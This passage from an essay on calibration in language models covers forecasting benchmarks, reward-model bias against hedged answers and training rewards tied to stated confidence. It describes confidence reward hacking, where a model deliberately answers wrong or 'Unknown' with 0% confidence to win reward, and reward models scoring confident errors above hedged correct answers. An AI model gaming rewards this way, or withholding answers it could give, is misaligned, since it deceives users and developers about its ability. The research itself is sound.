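The study's Brier scores need more care. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions, the highest accuracy in the table, but its Brier score on them was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If its probabilities had matched its answers, each right answer would have added at most 0.25 to the total and each wrong one at most 1. The worst possible average would have been:

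0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34

Some of the probabilities must therefore have been on the wrong side of 50%, probably because Karkar and Chopra define the Brier score by the probability of "yes" but asked each model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. For a correct "no" given with 85% confidence, the squared error should be 0.15², or about 0.02, but it becomes about 0.72 if the scoring program treats 85% as the probability of "yes". The published records support this explanation, because they convert the confidence in a "no" into a probability of "yes" in one example but not in another.

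GPT-4.1 may instead have given numbers that contradicted its answers. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have normal-looking scores on geopolitics, 0.14 and 0.12. Either way, a developer who trusted GPT-4.1's 0.40 might train it to hedge on a subject where it was usually right.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used a much larger set of questions, 3,000 resolved ones from the prediction market Polymarket. The models were given the question but not the market price, and they could not search. The table gives the Brier scores of four Claude models on questions that resolved after June 2025.

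| Subject | Questions | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.126 | 0.166 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.178 | 0.190 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.183 | 0.165 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.208 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.102 | 0.229 |

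Scores varied much more by subject than by model. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, whereas the largest overall difference between two Claude versions on the same questions was 0.009. All four models did fairly well on weather and fairly badly on sports.

Geopolitics was the best subject for Opus 4.1 and the worst for its successor, Opus 4.6. Their scores differed by 0.127 over 34 questions, or about 4.3 points of squared error in total. Five questions that one model got badly wrong and the other got right could account for that difference, so neither score is a sound basis for deciding how firmly a model should advise on geopolitics.

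The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. On the new questions, the correlation between two Claude models' errors averaged 0.75.

### Why an unpredictable subject can score well

Many questions about world politics are about whether something dramatic will happen soon, such as a ceasefire within a month, and usually it doesn't. If 21 of Karkar and Chopra's 25 geopolitics questions resolved "no", a program that always answered "no" would be right 84% of the time without any information about the world. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, 67% of the yes-or-no questions also resolved "no".

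Accuracy by subject depends partly on how people write the questions. Financial questions often have a threshold close to the current value. On 11 June 2025, with the S&P 500 share index near 6,000, one of Karkar and Chopra's questions was whether it would be above 6,050 two days later. Assuming that little will change is useful for forecasting a ceasefire but doesn't settle that question. Questions about whether the index would lose half its value in those two days would have made finance look very predictable.

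To separate skill from easy questions, a forecaster's Brier score can be compared with the score for always stating the subject's own base rate:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ Brier score for the base rate)

A forecaster with zero skill does no better than always stating the base rate. Li and colleagues make this comparison for all subjects together. Always stating the overall base rate would have scored about 0.216, and the Claude models improved on that by 0.024 to 0.033, a skill of 11 to 15%. But a comparison with a single base rate can't show which subjects the models were good at. The next table gives Sonnet 4.5's skill under different assumptions about how often the answer was "yes".

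| Subject | Assumed share of "yes" | Score for the base rate | Sonnet 4.5's score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 15% | 0.128 | 0.126 | 1% |
| Weather | 50% | 0.250 | 0.126 | 50% |
| Sports | 50% | 0.250 | 0.195 | 22% |

If 15% of the weather questions resolved "yes", Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no skill on weather and would have been more skilful at sports, even though its sports score was worse. If half of the weather questions resolved "yes", it showed considerable skill on weather.

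A low skill score also does not show whether the forecaster is weak or the subject is hard to predict. Comparing the forecaster with the best available rival helps to distinguish the two. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven language models on 104 football matches. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a Brier score of 0.497 for forecasts made two hours before each match. This score adds up the squared errors for a home win, a draw and an away win, so its scale differs from the one for yes-or-no questions. A forecast that gave each result a one-third chance would score 0.667.

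The bookmakers' final odds scored 0.498, so the difficulty of predicting football explains Gemini's modest score, and a better model might not do much better. An assistant in that position can give its probabilities and be confident that nobody has much better ones, even though it will often be wrong about who wins.

### What the tests leave out

The aide in the foreign ministry wants to know what sanctions would do, and forecasting benchmarks hardly test that. Alexander, who discussed this gap with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, distinguishes two kinds of question that go beyond ordinary forecasts. Conditional questions are about how likely an outcome is if something else happens first, while causal questions are about whether the first event would cause the outcome.

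His example is whether the US economy will be weak if the Democrats win the next election. A weak economy might push voters toward the Democrats and then persist after the election. In that case, the conditional answer would be "yes, probably", even if a Democratic victory did the economy no harm. Comparisons of states with and without sanctions have the same problem.

AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought current systems were still behind top superforecasters. They were working on a new benchmark to measure this.

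Researchers are also using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to study causal forecasts. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what happens with and without it. The game is far simpler than world politics, so success in it would be only weak evidence that a model can forecast the effects of real policies. But the experiment could show whether a model that forecasts events well also tends to forecast effects well.

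The tests also have short horizons. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved within about five months, so they are no evidence of how well AI can forecast fifteen years ahead. The tests use precisely worded questions with a date and a rule for settling the answer, whereas a user may ask whether relations will "improve".

Forecasters who are skilled in most subjects may also do poorly in an unusual one. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to put down to bad luck than a single miss, although some of the experts he mentions don't agree that there is a problem.

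### When caution is the error

Some forecasting agents are underconfident, whereas the proposal assumes that assistants are overconfident on unpredictable subjects. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, by FutureSearch, describes an audit in which expert human forecasters examined 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6. In several cases, the agent had reached the right answer in its reasoning and then backed away from it.

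One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York City's 2025 mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which gives 1.34 million. But it called the ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%. More than two million people voted. The agent's estimate supported a probability above 50%, though not near-certainty, because it was only slightly above the threshold. A forecast of 60% would have had a squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.56 for the agent's 25%.

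Two other cases came from foreign policy. The agent correctly described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, and cited a precedent, but gave this outcome an 8% chance. In November 2025, the Council adopted a resolution in the way the agent had described. The agent also gave a 10% chance that the United States or Venezuela would confirm direct contact by the end of the year, but President Trump telephoned Nicolás Maduro in November.

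These examples can't show how common the fault is, because the auditors looked only at forecasts that had gone badly. The same audit includes an overconfident forecast, which gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%. It fell by about 5%. Even when an agent is well calibrated, events it gives an 8% probability will sometimes happen. The mismatch between the agent's analysis and its final number is better evidence of excessive caution.

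Telling the agent to "be less confident" might not fix this, because the instruction is ambiguous. The agent had too little confidence in its own reasoning, but by forecasting 8% it was also very confident that nothing would happen. Moving towards 50% would have improved its forecast on the ceasefire resolution, but if it took the instruction to mean trusting dramatic predictions less, it might have gone even lower. As with the officials and the Canadian analysts, the right correction depends on the forecaster's own record.

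## Reward models: why assistants sound sure on every subject

To follow the proposal, an assistant has to sound surer on some subjects than on others. Some forecasting agents tend to be too cautious, but language models' stated confidence often varies much less than their accuracy. One suspected cause is the reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score answers. Developers use its scores to train the assistant, so if it scores hedged answers lower, the assistant can learn to hedge less on every subject.

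### How little stated confidence moves

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) gave four language models a person's 30 most recent choices from a catalogue of films, local businesses or toys. Each model recommended ten more items and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Between 97% and 99% of the recommended films were in the catalogue, but only 39% to 51% of the toys were.

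Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 in all twelve combinations of model and catalogue. It depended more on the model than on the catalogue, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaging about 73 and Mistral Large about 85. As a result, all four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys. Discarding the recommendations with the lowest confidence never cut the share of non-existent items by more than 1.65 percentage points.

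Ravikumar thinks the models were rating how good each recommendation was, not how likely the item was to exist. Someone who was asked "How sure are you about this film?" would probably also rate how good it was. When Ravikumar reworded the request to refer to the catalogue of businesses, Llama 3.3's average confidence rose from 75 to 86, while Claude's fell from 67 to 53. Both models named more real businesses than before, so at least one model's confidence moved in the wrong direction.

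Michael and colleagues' lifespan test avoids this ambiguity because each question specifies exactly what the probability refers to. The models' actual chance of success rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest version to the easiest, which allowed guesses to be off by up to 20 years, but their average confidence rose by only 46 points. They were overconfident on the hardest version and underconfident on the easiest, where they stated 80.5% confidence and their actual chance of success was 92.0%.

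People are also too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. Noise in how stated confidence tracks accuracy can produce this pattern, even without a preference for sounding sure. Stated confidence was much less noisy in the five models trained to reason at length, where its correlation with the actual chance of success averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 in the other six.

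Confidence can also be uniform without being high. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates for events such as a flood or a patient having cancer. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the estimates were. Intelligence analysts similarly distinguish the likelihood of a coup from their confidence in that judgement.

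The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether it used stronger phrases for higher values and used the whole scale. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The models mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", and the kind of event made no consistent difference.

This test was somewhat harsh because the standard deviation of the estimates in a set never exceeded about 7 percentage points, so a sensible reader might call most of the sets fairly certain. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the phrases with the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

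### How a small preference grows

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to both scores does not change the probability. The training data therefore determine how two answers about rain compare, but not how an answer about rain compares with one about sanctions.

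Suppose two answers are identical except that one begins "I'm not sure, but", and annotators choose the plain one 55% of the time. The formula then requires the plain answer's reward to be higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. A reward model that learns this difference accurately reflects the annotators' mild preference.

The next stage magnifies that preference. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, whose strength is usually written β, keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for where this process ends if it runs to its optimum:

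new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

The odds of a plain answer over a hedged one are therefore multiplied by e^(0.20/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.1 and about 55 when β is 0.05. Suppose an assistant initially hedges 10% of its answers about the weather and 60% of its answers about foreign policy, and the reward model scores plain answers slightly higher, by the same amount, on both subjects.

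| Stage | Weather answers hedged | Foreign policy answers hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 60% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 1.5% | 17% |
| After training, β = 0.05 | 0.2% | 2.6% |

The assistant started with roughly the proposed behaviour, but a 55–45 preference shrank the gap between the two subjects from 50 percentage points to about 2.

Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and hedged answers also differ from plain ones in other ways. Annotators will mark down a plain answer if they can see that it is wrong, and the reward model can learn to do the same. They can hardly check a claim about what sanctions will achieve in fifteen years the way they can check a sum, so I conjecture that wording may affect scores more on the subjects where the proposal calls for caution.

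Tests of reward models can miss the problem because they usually count how often the better answer gets the higher score. Doubling every score leaves that count unchanged, but it has the same effect on the assistant as halving β.

### The evidence for a bias against hedges

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest of the main studies. Its tests, run in 2023, compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. Versions trained only to predict text used more hedges than emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", while those trained on human preferences used more emphatic phrases than hedges. A version of GPT-3 that had learned from example answers, but not yet from preferences, still favoured hedges, which suggests the change came from the preference stage.

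In a test on questions about capital cities, using 30 common phrasings, an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between the plain and hedged scores implies that people would prefer the plain statement 99.7% of the time.

The human choices used to train this reward model were much less one-sided. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that annotators chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Since each choice has one chosen text and one rejected text, a text with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, so a text with an emphatic phrase was chosen about 48% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues compared the styles in pairs, hedged texts did worse than both plain and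 emphatic ones, and plain texts did slightly better than emphatic ones.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested numerical confidence instead of wording. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of better and worse answers and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer. Without that line, a reward model called ArmoRM scored the better answer higher in 92% of pairs. When the better answer had a confidence of 0 to 3 and the worse one had a confidence of 7 to 10, that share fell to 41%.

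Another test compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in the confidence score they stated. ArmoRM, a reward model, rated the more confident copy higher for 97% of the better answers, which is reasonable, but also for 87% of the worse ones. A second model, Tulu 2, did so for only 59% of the worse answers. It was trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The strength of the bias towards confident answers therefore varies among models trained on preferences.

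Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by a correct or an incorrect answer. A good reward model should rank the four versions in this order:

1. correct and direct
2. correct and hedged
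3. incorrect and hedged
4. incorrect and direct

A small penalty for hedging a correct answer is justified, but scoring that answer below a direct incorrect one is a mistake. When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

The oldest of the five, the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, lost only 9 points of accuracy, but it often did little better than chance and so had less accuracy to lose. The four newer models lost between 23 and 31 points, so the problem persisted in better reward models.

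The size of the OpenAssistant model's bias also depends heavily on the test. Its average scores on capital cities imply that it would almost always prefer plain statements. In the later study, it scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged one only 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the test set.

### Three ways to repair the scores

Leng and colleagues repaired a reward model by training it further on pairs of answers, with both the better and the worse answer given in a high-confidence and a low-confidence version. The extra training rewards it for scoring the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one when the answer is the better of the pair, and below it when the answer is the worse. The table shows how often the reward model gave the higher score to the version named first.

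| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer over worse answer, no confidence stated | 83% | 82% |
| High over low confidence, same better answer | 97% | 64% |
| High over low confidence, same worse answer | 94% | 38% |
| Better answer with low confidence over worse answer with high | 48% | 69% |

The repair reversed the preference for confident wrong answers and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. But it also greatly weakened the preference for confidence in good answers, where confidence is appropriate.

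Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence, scores the remaining answer and compares that score with a running average of past scores:

adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 2. An answer that scores 3 gets 3 + 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 3.8 if it states 90% confidence, but only 2.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%. The assistant therefore gains from sounding sure only when its answer scores above average.

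This method has a weakness when training covers many subjects. Bradley-Terry training determines the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, but not how high scores for that question are overall. If answers about sanctions happen to score higher than answers about rain, the method will reward confidence about sanctions for no good reason.

Leng and colleagues used both methods to train small assistants. The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on a test of common-sense questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, accuracy plus calibration error equals its average confidence. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit on its average confidence. The last column is the chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than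 guessing.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence | Right above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 72% | 0.208 | 93% | 59% |
| Ordinary preference training | 76% | 0.173 | 94% | 58% |
| Same, with requests to state confidence | 77% | 0.222 | 100% | 51% |
| Repaired reward model | 77% | 0.121 | 89% | 56% |
| Adjusted scores | 77% | 0.046 | 82% | 58% |

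Ordinary training hardly changed stated confidence. Leng and colleagues conclude that such training generally worsens calibration, but calibration error fell in 13 of their 24 comparisons across two models, six tests and two styles of prompt. In this example it fell because accuracy rose while confidence stayed about the same. Confidence rose to the top of the scale only when the training prompts included a request for a confidence score, which allowed the reward model to favor answers with high scores.

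Both repairs improved reliability by bringing confidence down towards accuracy, much as relabelling corrected Carla's overconfident rain forecasts. Neither improved resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An assistant needs resolution to tell a predictable subject from an unpredictable one.

Results were better when Leng and colleagues applied the idea to an assistant trained by direct preference optimisation and let it reason step by step through mathematics problems. The measure in the last column rose from 53% to 72%. But on professional knowledge, the repaired reward model left Llama with a calibration error of 0.43 when Llama reasoned step by step.

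Fein and colleagues adjust a reward model without retraining it. Before the model scores an answer, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers. They average these lists separately for hedged and direct answers, and use the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then remove each answer's component along that direction. If the list had only two numbers and the first represented hedging, an answer at (2, 5) would become (0, 5), and the score would depend only on the second number.

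The repair reduced the average loss of accuracy on hedged correct answers from 22.6 points to about zero, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The preference for direct answers also came to depend more on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. Before the repair, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct form of the correct answer above the hedged form on 99.7% of the academic questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it ranked incorrectly. Afterward, the figures were 65% and 34%.

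Removing too much of the component can destroy useful information. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence label each reward model favoured (low, medium or high) and whether the model had picked the correct answer. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model did best when they removed only half the component. They didn't train an assistant with the hedging repair, so its effect on what users read is unknown.

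### When one repair creates another bias

A correction to a reward model's scores can work on a fixed set of answers but fail once an assistant trains on the corrected scores. Lamparth and colleagues showed this with a length penalty, a common remedy for reward models that favour long answers. They trained a small Llama 3.2 assistant with scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting up to 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

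| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Right answer given higher confidence than wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the assistant became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have missed the problem.

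Hedges add length, which may explain the result. At the strongest penalty, a ten-token hedge loses 0.8 points, four times the difference that a 55–45 preference produces. Lamparth and colleagues call the general problem reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together, so when training can no longer increase the reward through one of them, it will do so through another.

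They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a real repair from a substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because the outcome depends on the answers the assistant produces after training, which may be quite different from the test set. The proof doesn't mean that every repair will fail. The practical remedy is to train an assistant on the repaired scores, or at least use them to select the best of many answers, and then measure several features of the result. None of the 30 published repairs that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough to rule out a substitution.

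The run without a length penalty left the assistant's stated confidence and accuracy at their original levels, even though its reward model, one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, had a hedging penalty of 27 points. A strongly biased reward model therefore doesn't always make an assistant more confident. This assistant had already been through its developer's own training, so the bias may have had its effect then. If the prompts seldom asked for a number, as in Leng and colleagues' ordinary training, that could also explain why its stated confidence didn't change. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

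### Whether the bias differs by subject

The calculation about weather and foreign policy assumed that the reward model penalized hedges equally on both subjects. Among these studies, Fein and colleagues' results by test set come closest to testing that assumption. The table shows how often each reward model scored a wrong answer higher when it was hedged than when it was direct. A good reward model would nearly always score the hedged version higher.

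| Reward model | School mathematics | Academic subjects | Trivia | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (oldest) | 27% | 38% | 31% | 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2% | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3% | 6% | 24% | 17% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6% | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1% | 2% | 8% | 10% |

The bias was strongest in mathematics for all five. Penalising hedges makes some sense there, since a capable assistant can work out the answer and should say it plainly. But all the answers in this comparison were wrong, so the reward models were scoring confident errors above hedged ones.

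On trivia, AllenAI-Llama-8B usually scored hedged wrong answers higher than confident wrong ones, as it should. This is the clearest evidence here that preference training doesn't always teach a reward model to penalize uncertainty. The model may have learned that some facts are easy to get wrong, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

These test sets are too broad to settle the question for the proposal. "Academic subjects" combines 57 fields, including several in medicine and law, and the published figures don't separate them. All the questions have known answers, but an annotator reading a forecast about sanctions can't yet know whether it is right. A developer could still repeat the test on answers about weather, medicine and foreign policy, since comparing a direct and a hedged version of the same sentence doesn't require knowing whether the forecast will come true.

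The effect of a general instruction to be careful also varies by subject. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) tested an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 532 yes-or-no factual questions in 11 subjects. When the model had to answer every question, it was wrong with at least 80% confidence on 21% of them. When it could decline and had to criticise its own reasoning first, that share fell to 6%, but it answered only 57% of the questions.

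Okutomi scored both policies with a version of the Brier score that counted a refusal as a forecast of 50%. The self-critical policy improved the score by 0.10 on medical epidemiology and on social statistics, but worsened it by 0.06 on technical standards and 0.05 on literature and media. Each subject had only 35 to 64 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that making an assistant more cautious on every subject can reduce accuracy where its confidence was already about right.

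Hedging is only one way to avoid commitment, and these experiments provide little evidence about the others. If the aide in the foreign ministry asks about sanctions, an assistant can list arguments on both sides without saying "I'm not sure" or estimating whether the sanctions will work. Annotators might well reward such an answer for being thorough and balanced, so reward models could discourage honest statements of uncertainty while encouraging vagueness. To find out, researchers would need to compare vague answers with ones that give a clear probability, as well as hedged answers with direct ones.

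## Training methods that tie confidence to outcomes

Fixes to reward models still depend on human preferences, and annotators often can't tell whether an answer is right. When a question has a known answer, developers can instead reward the model for getting it right. Whether this trains the model to express uncertainty accurately depends on how the grading treats "I don't know".

### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

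Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores below abstaining. For example, a model with no information about a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so a guess earns about 0.003 points on average.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that grading which gives no credit for admitting ignorance is one reason models keep stating falsehoods confidently, even after training meant to stop it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

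Kalai, Nachum and colleagues followed this up in *Nature* with *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), which compares two OpenAI models on obscure factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by accuracy scores, so the grading can encourage guessing even in a model that never trains on the benchmark.

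Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, an answer earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p − t, so answering raises the expected score exactly when p is above the threshold. The table shows the results for a model with a 60% chance of being right.

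| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula and the later article both give 3.) The reasoning is the same as in the cost-loss rule for rain.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice independently and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a 1-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

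The models adjusted to the stated penalty, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues report that at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

A developer can use such penalties in training as well as in tests. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty gives the model only one threshold. A model trained with a penalty of 1 learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, which may suit a film recommendation but not a drug dose. Some researchers have therefore trained a separate model for each penalty. The 2026 paper instead describes a single model trained to follow whatever threshold the prompt states, and reports that this training largely preserves the model's general abilities.

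However, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that few users state a threshold. Users don't need to state one if the assistant reports its confidence as a number, because they can compare that number with their own threshold. The developer then needs a reward that leads the assistant to report its confidence honestly.

### A reward for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule is a reward for stated probabilities that is highest on average when the speaker states the true probability. The Brier score has this property. Suppose an answer has a true chance p of being right, and the model states a confidence of q. If the answer is right, the model loses (1 − q)², and if it is wrong, the model loses q². The average loss is:

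p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the model can't change it by stating a different number. The first term is a square, so its minimum is zero, which it reaches when q = p. The model therefore has the lowest expected loss when it states the true chance.

If the true chance is 60%, a model that states 60% has an average squared-error loss of 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.24. Stating 100% raises the average to 0.40, because the loss is 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong.

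The loss must square the error, because a loss equal to the absolute difference between confidence and outcome would train the model to claim certainty whenever it was more than 50% sure. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence would lose 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 on average, while stating 100% would lose only 0.40.

The Brier reward can also be derived from the stated thresholds. Suppose a model states a confidence of q, and a grader counts it as answering at every threshold below q and abstaining at every threshold above. To keep the penalties finite, the grader multiplies the points at each threshold t by 2(1 − t), so a right answer earns 2(1 − t) and a wrong one loses 2t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*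 (2025) shows that these scores equal the Brier reward, which is one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. Training on this one reward therefore prepares a model for users with any threshold.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had arrived at the same reward in a different way. Their method, RLCR, is short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Reinforcement learning is training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model reasons about the question, answers it, reasons about what might be wrong with the answer, and then states its confidence.

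The reward includes a point for a right answer because a model trained on the Brier score alone could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and lose nothing. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would lose 0.24 on average. With the extra point, an answer with probability p of being right, given with matching confidence, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which is 0.36 when p is 60%. This is more than the 0 points for a deliberate error whenever p is above 0, and it rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

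### How a reward can pay for wrong answers

The balance between the two parts of the reward is easy to upset. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if the squared error counts more heavily. If the squared error has a weight of k, an honest attempt earns p − k × p(1 − p) on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence still earns 0.

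| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, k = 1 | Honest attempt, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 |

At k = 2, the model gets a higher reward on average by deliberately answering wrong whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. They trained Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, on questions that require combining facts from several documents, some of which they had removed at random. The table shows the model's accuracy after training with different rewards.

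| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Right answers and Brier score, k = 1 | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Right answers and Brier score, k = 2 | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With k = 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, which fits the theory that the model stops trying to answer questions it is unlikely to get right. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost nothing on one set of mathematics problems but made hardly any difference on another. Tan and colleagues don't know what determines whether the problem appears, so a developer can't rely on one successful run.

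This failure would be easy to overlook in a domain such as foreign policy. A model that answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and it seems to follow the proposal by holding back on a hard subject. But it may have been able to give a useful answer with 40% confidence.

Tan and colleagues leave open how to grade a model that says there is not enough information to answer. Researchers could count that as a correct answer and expect the model to give it with high confidence, or they could require a guess with very low confidence. Developers would have to choose between these before training an assistant to hold back, because "nobody can know this" can be either the right reply to the aide's question about sanctions or an excuse for not answering it.

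A model can learn biased confidence even from a reward that is highest, on average, when it states the true probability. Under the Brier score, overstating or understating confidence by 20 percentage points adds the same amount to the average loss, 0.2² = 0.04. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalise one error more than the other. In theory, a model should still state the true probability, but in practice their models tended towards whichever error was penalised less. A developer who worries most about overconfidence could deliberately penalise it more, but the reward that most strongly favoured caution also cut accuracy on the easy questions in a hard mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

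### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues' paper and a related one, *Rewarding Doubt*, appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Both test whether a model that learns to state its confidence accurately on one kind of question also does so on others, which matters for an assistant that answers questions on many subjects.

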